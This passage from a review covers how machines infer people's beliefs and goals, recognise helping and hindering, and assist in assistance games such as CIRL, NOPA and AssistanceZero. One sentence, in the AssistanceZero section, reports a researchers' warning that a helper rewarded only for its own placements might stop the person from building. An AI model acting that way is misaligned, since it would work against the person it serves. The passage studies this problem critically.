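Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. Nobody in the simulator walks to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. A version of the network without the belief estimate predicted destinations about equally well in the standard tests. The belief estimates were poor, partly because pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 places were closed, which left the network few examples to learn from. The network was better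 at detecting such beliefs when they were more common.

The researchers also used the simulator to find where each pedestrian would have gone with the edited preferences or beliefs. The network's best guess matched in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five guesses included the right place in 33 to 47 per cent. Both the edits and the simulator's results show that the network uses the preferences it has inferred, at least roughly, but makes little use of the beliefs, even though its designers gave it a separate place for them and the correct answers to learn from.

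## Recognising when one agent helps or hinders another

Psychologists call helping a second-order goal because it depends on someone else's goal. A helper may open a door, carry an object, push someone uphill or step out of the way, and each counts as help only because of what the other agent was trying to do. An observer can see what an agent wants when it goes to a heart on the screen, but helping has no such visible target.

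Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, describe what an observer has to infer to recognise helping in a scene that infant researchers often use. A lion puppet tries and fails to open a box with a toy inside. A dog puppet opens the box, and the lion takes the toy. The observer has to infer that the lion wants the toy, that the box must be opened first, and that the lion can't open it alone. The observer then has to connect the dog's action to the lion's goal and reject the simpler explanation that the dog wanted the box open for its own reasons.

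Movement alone is rarely enough to tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another. In *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who picks up an object beside another person and carries it in the direction that person is walking. This is probably help, but it depends on both people's intentions and their relationship.

### A weight on someone else's reward

The usual formula gives a helper a stake in the other agent's success:

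U(helper) = R(own goal) + α · R(other's goal) − C(action)

The weight α sets how much an agent values another agent's reward. If α is positive, the agent gains when the other succeeds, so it will help. If α is negative, it gains when the other fails, so it will hinder. If α is zero, it ignores the other agent. The formula isn't tied to any particular action, so it covers every form of help.

The general formula can describe someone who helps a friend on the way to their own lunch, but the published versions are narrower and cannot. In Ullman, Baker and colleagues' *Help or Hinder* (2009), an agent has either a goal of its own or a social goal, never both. Netanyahu and colleagues allow α to be only −1, 0 or 1, and an agent's own goal counts only when α is 0.

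An observer can infer α and the agents' goals together by inverse planning. This is harder when one agent is helping, because a helper must predict what the other agent will do, so the helper's planner needs a second planner inside it. In principle, the second agent could also be predicting the helper, and the nesting could continue forever. Ullman and colleagues stop after one level. Their helper predicts the other agent's plans, while the other agent treats the helper as moving more or less at random.

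### A boulder in the path

Suppose a boulder forces a small agent to take four extra steps to reach a flower, and a large agent nearby can push the boulder aside in three moves. Ullman and colleagues set the cost of a move at 1 and of standing still at 0.1, so the total cost of pushing is 2.7 higher than that of waiting for three turns. They also set the efficiency parameter β at 2. If the large agent makes a single choice between pushing and waiting, it pushes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), where g is its net gain from pushing rather than waiting.

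| What the large agent wants | Gain from pushing | Probability of pushing if the boulder blocks the path | Probability if it blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help (α = 1) | 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| The boulder moved, worth 4 to it | 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nothing in particular (α = 0) | −2.7 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| To hinder (α = −1) | −4 − 2.7 = −6.7 | Almost 0 | 0.004 |

The gains in the second column are for a boulder that blocks the path. If the observer starts with all four explanations equally likely and sees the large agent push, it can practically rule out hindering and indifference. But helping and wanting the boulder moved each end up with a probability of about 0.50, because the push is equally likely under both.

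A second scene can distinguish a helper from an agent that likes moving boulders. This time the boulder lies off the small agent's route, so moving it would save no steps. A helper should leave it alone, while an agent that likes moving boulders should push it again. If the large agent leaves the boulder alone, the probability that it was helping in the first scene rises to 0.93.

Adults seem to use evidence of this kind. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by He and colleagues in which adults were most likely to see an ambiguous action as help when it was an inefficient way for the actor to reach an object for itself and it made the other agent's task easier.

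The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of α. Pushing is worthwhile only if 4α exceeds 2.7, so an agent that pushes probably has an α above 0.7. If it then refuses to push a heavier boulder, at an extra cost of 6 for the same four steps, its α is probably below 1.5.

### How well the formula matches adults

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short films of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large agent could push both boulders and the small agent. The large agent's moves always succeeded, whereas about 40 per cent of the small agent's moves failed. Each of the 24 scenarios stopped at four points, and at each point the adults said whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small agent.

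The researchers compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how far each was from the flower. They fitted the cue model's weights to the adults' answers. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with those answers.

| Judgement about the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
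| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Means to help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Means to hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All judgements after the complete film | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cue model could identify ordinary goals, since an agent that wants the flower gets closer to it. It could also detect when the large agent had a social goal, but it often rated helping and hindering about equally likely. The model transferred poorly to new scenarios. When it was fitted to scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one, its correlation with people's answers was only 0.42.

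People's judgements differed from the model's in one case. The small agent was already next to the room with the flower when the large agent came up from below, pushed it one step forward and left for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. In the model it was not, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people help others towards goals they think are hopeless, which never happens in their model. Adults may therefore give some credit for trying to help as well as for the benefit.

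The films also don't test the hardest question in the boulder example, which is whether an agent wanted the boulder moved for its own sake. The adults and the model had to choose among four goals, and that was not one of them.

### Simulating bodies as well as plans

In these mazes a push always works, but in real life help often depends on how strong each agent is. Netanyahu and colleagues built the PHASE dataset to capture this. It contains 500 animations, each 10 to 25 seconds long, in which two agents, drawn as trapezoids, move among walls, coloured corners and up to two circles. A physics engine computes every collision. The agents differ in size and strength and see only what lies in a cone in front of them. In one animation, a weak agent struggles to move a circle until the other comes to help. In another, an agent is moving a circle when the other takes it away.

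Ying and colleagues have since used PHASE for a larger comparison of people and models. Two hundred adults watched the 100 test films between them, with 20 people judging each film. They chose each agent's goal from a list of 36 and said whether the pair were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, they identified 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relations correctly, compared with about 3 per cent and 33 per cent expected from guessing.

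Their model, SIMPLE, runs a planner and a physics engine together:

1. From the observed movements, it proposes 15 hypotheses. Each states both agents' goals, how strong they are, and whether one is helping or hindering the other.
2. For each hypothesis, the planner chooses the agents' actions and the physics engine works out what happens. The result is a simulated film.
3. It compares the simulated and real paths. The further apart they are, the less probable the hypothesis.
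4. It picks a stretch of the film, favouring those where the two differ most, proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch, and decides whether to accept it.
5. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that share a goal or relation.

SIMPLE's accuracy on relations did not differ significantly from people's in any type of scene. Its accuracy on goals was clearly lower than people's only in competition scenes, where both agents want the same circle in different corners. SIMPLE got 59 per cent of these goals right and people got 76 per cent, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for SIMPLE runs from 41 to 77 per cent.

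In one film that SIMPLE misinterpreted, the green agent steals a circle from the red one to take it to a different corner. SIMPLE recognised red's goal but inferred that green might only want to keep the circle away from red's corner. It confused wanting something for oneself with wanting the other to fail. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues draw the same distinction for infants, who might understand hindering as spite or as a side effect of two agents wanting the same thing. They know of no study that has tested which interpretation is correct. Ying and colleagues label both cases adversarial, so SIMPLE still got 91 per cent of the relations in competitive scenes right.

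A neural network called SocialGNN got none of those relations right. It represents each frame as a graph, with links between things that touch, and learns to classify the film from how the graph changes. In a tug-of-war, both agents hold the same circle and all three move together, much as they do when two agents carry a circle between them, so SocialGNN often mistook competition for cooperation. SIMPLE can test that interpretation by simulating two agents trying to move the circle to the same corner. They would carry it there fairly directly, which doesn't match the jerky movement in the film.

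Without the physics engine, inverse planning was good at recognising when two agents were acting independently, but it identified only 35 per cent of their goals correctly in those scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 vision-language model that Google has since superseded, also did poorly on scenes with competition.

SIMPLE has a large advantage over people and the networks. It uses the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the films, so simulating the right hypothesis can often reproduce the observed movements. Like SocialGNN, it also receives the positions and movements of the agents and objects as data, whereas Gemini and the human viewers had to work from the films. The results are good evidence that simulating forces helps to distinguish a fight over an object from a joint effort, but we can infer little from them about how SIMPLE would do with films of people, whose behaviour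 was not generated by a programmed planner and physics engine.

### Eight tasks with several agents

PHASE requires explicit labels, which infants can't give. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) instead extends the method of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) to scenes with several agents. The new benchmark has eight tasks, each with 1,000 pairs of films in BIB's format, and models train on twelve other kinds of scene.

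Their baseline is a transformer trained without labels to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and one randomly chosen familiarisation trial. The score is again pairwise accuracy.

| Task | What the observer sees | Expected ending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: social | An agent has kept going up to one of two others, which then move in different ways | It copies the one it went up to | 38.6% |
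| Approach: instrumental | The same, but the movement could also be a direct route to an object | Copying becomes less likely | 50.2% |
| Object goal: agent | A shape that moves by itself always goes to the same object, and the objects then swap places | It follows the object | 40.8% |
| Object goal: object | The same, but a spinner knocks the shape along | It goes to the old place | 53.5% |
| True belief | An agent watches another move its goal to a different room | It searches the new room | 97.5% |
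| False belief | The agent is away when this happens | It searches the old room | 2.4% |
| Helping | One agent removes a barrier for another while a third does nothing | The helped agent goes to the helper | 60.7% |
| Hindering | One agent puts a barrier in another's way while a third does nothing | The hindered agent goes to the bystander | 58.3% |

The belief tasks show why the benchmark uses pairs, as a high score on one task can be misleading by itself. The network scored 97.5 per cent when the agent had seen the object move but only 2.4 per cent when the agent had not, because the network nearly always expected the agent to go where the object really was. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may not have understood that the grey blocks in these scenes hide things from the agent.

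The object-goal tasks are meant to separate agents from lifeless things, as Woodward's controls did. The network was slightly biased towards the old place in both cases. The bias was a little stronger for the self-moving shape, when it should have been weaker.

The network did better than chance on both helping and hindering, since guessing on 1,000 pairs would seldom give a score more than about 3 points away from 50 per cent. A rule such as "go to whoever moved the barrier" can't explain both results, because it would score 100 per cent on helping and 0 on hindering. The network was still wrong in about four pairs out of ten.

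Some of those errors may have little to do with helping. In one hindering film, the network correctly predicted that the agent would go to the bystander but drew it arriving at the wrong corner. In training, the main agent in hindering scenes had always started near the top of the grid, and the network seems to have learned that route. The familiarisation trial was also chosen at random. Some of these trials only introduce the agent's goal, before any barrier appears, so the network sometimes had to judge the ending without having seen anyone help or hinder.

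These scores are for one 2024 network trained only on such films. Li and colleagues did not test the Bayesian model that nearly solves BIB, because that model follows a single agent and needs rules written for each task.

### What should count as the right answer?

Adult judgements are a reasonable standard for the correct answers in PHASE, since two halves of the participants agreed almost perfectly on goals and relations. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from earlier infant studies rather than from infants who watched the benchmark's own films, and findings in that literature conflict on what infants see when one character helps another.

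Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues compare three accounts in detail and reject a fourth, that infants see the helper as imitating the other character.

| How infants might understand the dog's action | What they should expect if so |
|---|---|
| It makes the lion's goal cheaper or more rewarding | The dog helps only when this saves the lion effort, and saving more effort counts as helping more |
| It makes an impossible goal possible | Rescuing a failed attempt counts as help, but making an easy task easier does not |
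| The dog and the lion are working towards a shared goal | It is no surprise if the dog takes the toy, and infants like the two equally |
| The dog is copying the lion to be friendly | Help that looks nothing like the lion's own action does not count |

The first account is the utility formula, and the paper suggests that adults reason this way. This would be demanding for an infant, who would have to compare the lion's effort with the effort it would have made without the dog. The typical infant experiment can't distinguish between the first three accounts, because it shows a character that fails alone and then succeeds with help.

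Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested whether infants consider what a helper knows. Ten-month-olds watched a lion repeatedly choose one of two toys. Doors then blocked the lion's way to both toys. One elephant lifted the door to the toy the lion had chosen, and another lifted the door to the other toy. The elephants made the same movements, so imitation could not explain a preference between them. Infants preferred the elephant that opened the way to the chosen toy if the elephants had seen the lion choose, but not if they had been offstage while it chose.

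That would mean infants discount lucky accidents. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues note that infants may instead recognise unwitting help without liking those who give it. The evidence also relies on which puppet infants choose, and the ManyBabies consortium found no reliable preference for helpers when it repeated the best-known experiment of this kind.

Looking times may be more informative here, because an infant can expect someone to help without liking them for it. In *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025) showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character pushing another up a hill and a third pushing it down. Later, the helper and the hinderer took turns moving aside a wall that blocked a path.

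| Who needed the wall moved | Infants | Mean look when the former hinderer helped | Mean look when the former helper helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same character as before | 52 | 20.9 s | 17.2 s |
| A new character | 52 | 19.4 s | 19.6 s |

Infants looked longer when the hinderer helped the character it had hindered before, but showed no such expectation about a newcomer, and the two results differed significantly. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants took the help as a sign of a relationship between two characters, not of a generally helpful nature. Contact or moving together is a less likely explanation, because the helper on the hill pushed the other character directly, while in the test it touched only the wall and moved across the other's path. However, the infants had seen the helper help only one partner, so they may have had too little evidence to infer a general trait. Other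 studies suggest that infants expect characters who have behaved badly to treat new partners badly too.

This disagreement is about whether α in the formula describes an agent, which would have one α for everybody if helpfulness is a trait, or a pair of agents, as it would if helping reflects a relationship. PHASE defines α for a pair, but its films never contain a third agent, so they can't be used to tell which reading a model has adopted. Li and colleagues' helping task can't be used for this either, because its only question is whether the helped agent will approach its helper.

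Psychologists disagree in a similar way about why infants help. Some think a toddler who hands over a marker is concerned about what the other person needs. Others think the toddler likes to see actions completed, or simply wants to interact with someone. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues warn against using infants' own helping to judge how they understand help between others, since a child may understand the scene and still be too shy to help.

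Existing benchmarks implicitly adopt a particular account of helping. The list of 36 goals in Ying and colleagues' study has no entry for helping, so an agent that helps another carry a circle to a corner counts as wanting the circle there. This is the shared-goal account, and a model can get a perfect score without working out whose goal it was. A more demanding benchmark would need scenes for which the accounts lead to different predictions, such as a helper that keeps the toy, help that saves almost no effort, or a newcomer in trouble. Until psychologists know how infants respond to such scenes, a machine's answers can't be judged infant-like or not.

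The adult understanding of helping is the better standard for a machine meant to help people, whatever infants turn out to think. Someone building a model aeroplane may only want help finding a part, but a machine that considered only the shared goal of finishing the aeroplane with the least total effort might build it for them.

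## Helping by inferring what the other wants

To find the aeroplane builder's missing part in time, a machine has to infer the goal while the person is still building, because even a correct inference would be useless if it came only as the last piece went on.

Most helpers designed for this purpose repeat four steps:

1. Watch the person's latest action.
2. Update the probability of each goal the person might have, for example by inverse planning.
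3. Compare the options, which may include helping with the likeliest goal, doing something useful for several goals, waiting and asking.
4. Carry out one step of the best option, then watch again.

Helping gives the helper new evidence about the person's goal. If the helper puts a plate on the table and the person takes it away, the helper probably inferred the wrong goal.

### The assistance game

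Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human H and a robot R play it, and it has the following parts:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- **S** is the set of situations the world can be in.
- **Aᴴ and Aᴿ** are the actions open to the human and the robot.
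- **T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)** is the probability that situation s turns into s′ after both have acted.
- **Θ** is the set of possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- **R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)** is the reward, which both players receive.
- **P₀(s₀, θ)** gives the initial probabilities of situations and goals, which both players know.
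- **γ**, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximise the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) over all time steps t. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on what it has observed.

The robot shares the human's reward without adopting the human's desires. If it watches someone who wants coffee every morning, it should want that person to have coffee, not want coffee itself. In the formula for helping and hindering, this is an agent with α = 1 and no goal of its own. Toddlers come to the task already motivated to help, whereas the robot has that motive by definition and only has to work out what would help.

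Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally if it tracks only the current situation and its beliefs about θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the situation. Such problems are much easier to solve than general games with hidden information, but for most practical tasks they still cannot be solved exactly.

Nothing in the game explicitly rewards waiting or asking. They pay off because the robot's reward depends on the true goal, which it does not know. Let o be what the person does next and R′ the reward for acting one step later:

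Value of acting now = maxₐ Σ P(θ) R(a; θ)

Value of watching first = Σ P(o) · maxₐ Σ P(θ | o) R′(a; θ)

In the second line, the helper chooses its action a after seeing o, so its choice can depend on what the person does. If there were no penalty for delay, watching first could never be worse. The same formula applies to asking, with the person's answer as o and the trouble of answering as a penalty.

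### Act now or watch one more step?

In the inverse-planning example, the agent had chosen object B eight times and then took a step towards A. With β at 1, a helper should now assign a probability of 0.45 to A and 0.55 to B. Suppose that correct help now would save the agent five steps, wrong help would add three, and each step of waiting would reduce the possible saving by one.

| Option | Expected saving in steps |
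|---|---|
| Help with B now | 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 3 = 1.4 |
| Watch one more step, then help | 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 3 ≈ 3.2 |
| Ask, if answering costs the agent one step | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The 0.88 is the chance that the agent's next step is towards the object it wants. The helper should therefore guess that the agent wants whichever object it steps towards, and this guess will be right 88 per cent of the time.

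After that step, the helper should stop watching and help. If the agent moves towards A again, the probability of A rises to 0.86, and helping is worth 0.86 × 4 − 0.14 × 3, or about 3.0. If the agent moves towards B, the probability of B rises to 0.90, and helping is worth about 3.3. Waiting another step would be no better, because even a helper certain of the goal could then save only three steps.

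With these values, a helper should act at once if it is more than about 77 per cent sure of the goal. The best choice also depends on the penalty for a mistake and how reliably the agent moves towards its goal. If the penalty for wrong help were ten steps, helping with B now would have an expected value of −1.75, worse than doing nothing. With β at 0.2, watching one more step would raise the helper's accuracy only to 0.60 and would be worth 1.2, less than acting on the uncertain guess. A helper that wrongly believes an agent is efficient will wait for the next step, expecting stronger evidence than it can provide, and then trust that evidence too much.

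### Teaching a helper that is watching

A person may have reason to act differently when they know a helper is watching. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A robot that has learned nothing about θ puts it at 0.5 on average, so it makes 50 of each, which it expects to be worth 50, rather than 90 of one kind, which it expects to be worth 45.

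Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But if the person made two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if the person made one of each, it would make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, and it is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

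*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" in the game's original name to this incentive to be informative. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that the person acts as if alone. A helper that makes this assumption may have the wrong model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how badly such a helper can fail.

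In one example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the sides, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b of 0.25. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that assumes the person is simply building the shape they want raises this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), or 0.4, because someone who wanted the tall shape might also have started at the side. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot puts the last block at the side. Either way it builds the tall shape, so the person cannot get the wide one.

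A robot that reads actions as signals also reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have made this clear by starting on top, so a person who starts at the side must want the wide one. The table shows how often each pairing builds the right shape if one person in four wants the wide one.

| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person sends signals |
|---|---|---|
| Takes actions at face value | 75% | 75% |
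| Reads actions as signals | 62.5% | 100% |

The signal-reading robot does worst with someone who isn't signalling, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. Consistent with this, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where both players share the reward, a pair does better when the human teaches and the robot takes the human's actions at face value than when the human doesn't teach and the robot expects to be taught.

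Lazarski and Fisac still favour reading actions as signals, because it gives people more control over the outcome. The argument is convincing for a machine that someone uses every day and can learn to steer, but less so for one that helps strangers. Their proof also covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty, and they checked it by calculation, not with people.

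Even with the right model of the person, good policies can be hard to compute. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly, with the assistant seeing only the person's actions. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would earn. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in the worst case, though particular tasks may be much easier.

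### Helping in a simulated home

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tested helpers in simulated apartments and cited Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers as an example of what machines still could not do. A goal in the benchmark is a list of statements about where things should end up, such as any two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Each goal contains two to eight statements of 30 possible types, drawn from everyday activities such as washing dishes or putting away groceries.

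The helper first watches a recording of a simulated person completing the task. It then joins that person in a different apartment, where they have the same goal. Its main score is speedup:

speedup = (steps the person needs alone ÷ steps needed with the helper) − 1

If a task takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 0.25. A negative speedup means the helper slowed the person down.

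A neural network inferred the goals from the recordings. On new goals from familiar activities, 85 per cent of the statements it proposed were correct, and it found 96 per cent of the true ones. A helper that planned its actions from these inferred goals sped up the work. The same planner with a randomly chosen goal was worse than no helper, because it kept undoing what the person had done. A less capable helper with the wrong goal would do less harm, because it would undo less. The planner with the random goal undid the person's work in 40 per cent of all its episodes and in 65 per cent of those that involved groceries or preparing a meal.

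The network did worse when a goal combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Only 68 per cent of the statements it proposed for these goals were correct, and it found 64 per cent of the true ones. The simulated person completed 95.4 per cent of these tasks alone within the limit of 250 steps, but only 88.6 per cent with the helper. The average speedup was still 0.21, so reporting speedup alone would have hidden the lower completion rate.

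A helper with the right goal can also get in the way. Puig and colleagues saw helpers block the person's path because they planned which object to fetch without considering where the person would walk. Some moved objects without the person seeing, so the person had a false belief about where the objects were. A helper that acted at random was sometimes useful because it opened cupboards and let the person see inside.

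Twelve people then took the simulated person's place in 90 trials. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same, but people finished more tasks with the random-goal helper than the simulated person did. When people noticed a conflict, they worked on another part of the task first, whereas the simulated person kept competing over the same objects. Tests with simulated partners may therefore exaggerate how much a bad helper harms people who can adapt.

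### Inferring and helping at the same time

The helper in Watch-And-Help sees a complete recording first, so it never has to decide how long to watch. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an online version, in which the helper gets no recording and joins the person at the start. There are 661 possible goals. Setting a table, for example, can mean putting out one to three sets of plates, forks and glasses, with either of two kinds of glass, on either of two tables.

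The NOPA helper keeps up to 20 hypotheses about the person's goal:

1. A neural network compares the current state of the home with its initial state and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, the helper drops every hypothesis whose predicted plan does not include that action.
4. When no hypotheses remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new ones.

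The helper then scores possible subgoals, such as getting a plate onto a table or into the person's hand. With the weights that Puig and colleagues chose, the value of a subgoal e is

V(e) = p(e) · max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − L_H(e) − 5D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of hypotheses that include the subgoal, L_M(e) is the number of steps the person would need to reach it, and L_H(e) is the number the helper would need. D(e) measures how much further the home would be from its initial state.

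The formula explains why NOPA may hand someone a plate instead of putting it on a table. Suppose half the hypotheses involve the kitchen table and half the coffee table. The person would need 30 steps to get a plate onto the kitchen table, and the helper would need 12. Ignoring D, putting the plate there is worth 0.5 × (30 − 12) − 12, or −3. In every hypothesis, the person holds a plate at some point. If that would take the person 25 steps and the helper 8, handing it over is worth (25 − 8) − 8, or 9.

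The helper needs no special rule for waiting, because keeping things as they are has a value of zero and it acts only when some subgoal scores higher. In one episode, it stood still until the person picked up a fork at step 8, then went to fetch a plate. The term D also gives the helper a reason to return things that turn out not to be needed. Without it, the helper was only slightly slower but caused 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home.

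NOPA gave a higher speedup than every other method that had to infer the goal, including one that acted only on the most probable goal and one that did not check its proposals with a planner. It also did better than a method that looked for subgoals common to many goals without inferring which goal the person had. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, the practical upper limit for this setup.

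Testing with a simulated person gives NOPA an advantage, because NOPA predicts the person's actions with the same kind of planner that controls the person. In a fairer test, with 10 real participants and 40 trials, the ranking of the methods did not change, and NOPA's speedup was not significantly lower than with the simulated person. But this comparison used only ten tasks, so it could have missed a substantial drop.

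### A helper for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

A helper can propose and check 661 goals, but it can't do this when there are too many goals to list. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistance game with this problem, set in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house to be built. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each holds air or another type of block. Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal and lose 1 for every wrong one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

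The helper estimates how likely each type of block is to belong in each cell, rather than listing possible houses. If a certain cell should hold stone with probability 0.7, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The helper can therefore dig a foundation, which nearly every house needs, while it is still unsure about the roof.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and its reward also depended on what the person did, so it had difficulty learning which of its own actions had helped.

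Rewarding the helper only for the blocks it placed worked slightly better, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. Such a helper may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero searches through possible sequences of moves, but this requires it to know the result of each move and what counts as winning. A helper knows neither what the person will do next nor what the finished house should look like. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to estimate four things: which of the helper's actions look promising, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each cell, and what the person will do next. The search then works as follows:

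1. It picks an action for the helper, favouring those with a high estimated value, those the network considers promising and those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the blocks that might belong in each cell.
4. It continues until it reaches a position it has not seen before, estimates the future reward from there, and uses this to update the values of the actions that led to it.

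After many such simulations, the helper tends to choose the action that the search picked most often. Training adjusts the network to match the search results, the rewards received, the true house and the person's real actions. This separates working out the goal from deciding how to act, whereas PPO had to learn both together from the same noisy rewards.

The table shows results on houses that the helpers had not trained on. The first four rows use a simulated person trained to imitate human players. The last four use a more capable one, which combines imitation with planning.

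| Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
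| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

The two imitation methods resemble common ways of training language models. The first, like a program that completes code, predicts what the person will do and does it when confident. The second starts from the same network and learns from recordings of an expert human helper. Both methods barely reduced the person's work. But the expert recordings came from only nine building sessions, so this result is weak evidence of how well imitation would work with much more data. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they hope to replace.

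The choice of simulated person made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people, based partly on recordings of five real people. After five minutes, those trained only to earn reward had built nearly the whole house, while real people had built 42 per cent. Helpers trained with these unrealistically efficient partners performed worst across the different simulated people. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. The best partners combined imitation with planning. A few hours of recordings can therefore improve a helper more than assuming that people are nearly optimal.

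In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the imitation helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation helper 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they particularly liked how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

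This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful helper when there are too many goals to list. The study is small, though, and because all the houses came from the same collection, it does not show how the helper would act for someone who wanted to build something else, such as a ship.

### Committing too early

A helper that settles on one goal too soon no longer benefits from watching the person. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MindZero*, using the online version of Watch-And-Help. They trained a small language model to list several possible goals with probabilities, and rewarded it when those goals made the person's actions likely, so it needed no labels for the true goals. An entropy bonus in the reward discouraged the model from putting nearly all its probability on one goal.

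The trained model gave an average speedup of 19.1 per cent. When it was limited to its best guess, the speedup fell to 10.3 per cent, and without the entropy bonus it fell to 5.2 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the speedup of 1.29 in the NOPA study, where the helper knew the goal and could see the whole home.

A helper that changes its guesses too readily is just as unhelpful. In a grid-world task from the same study, two larger general-purpose models changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. MindZero was also tested with 12 human participants, where it gave a speedup of 19.7 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model before training.

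Speedup does not measure whether people like the timing of help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, studied timing separately from goal inference, using sliding-block puzzles in which the helper always knew the goal and the best moves. Their 66 participants could either press a button for help or choose in advance how long they had to be idle before help arrived. Performance was similar, but people viewed the helper more positively with the timer. Ten seconds without a move is only a rough sign that someone is stuck, but here the participants had chosen how long a pause should trigger help. It may therefore be sensible to let people set the threshold for acting in a helper that estimates their goals.

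### Goals outside the helper's list

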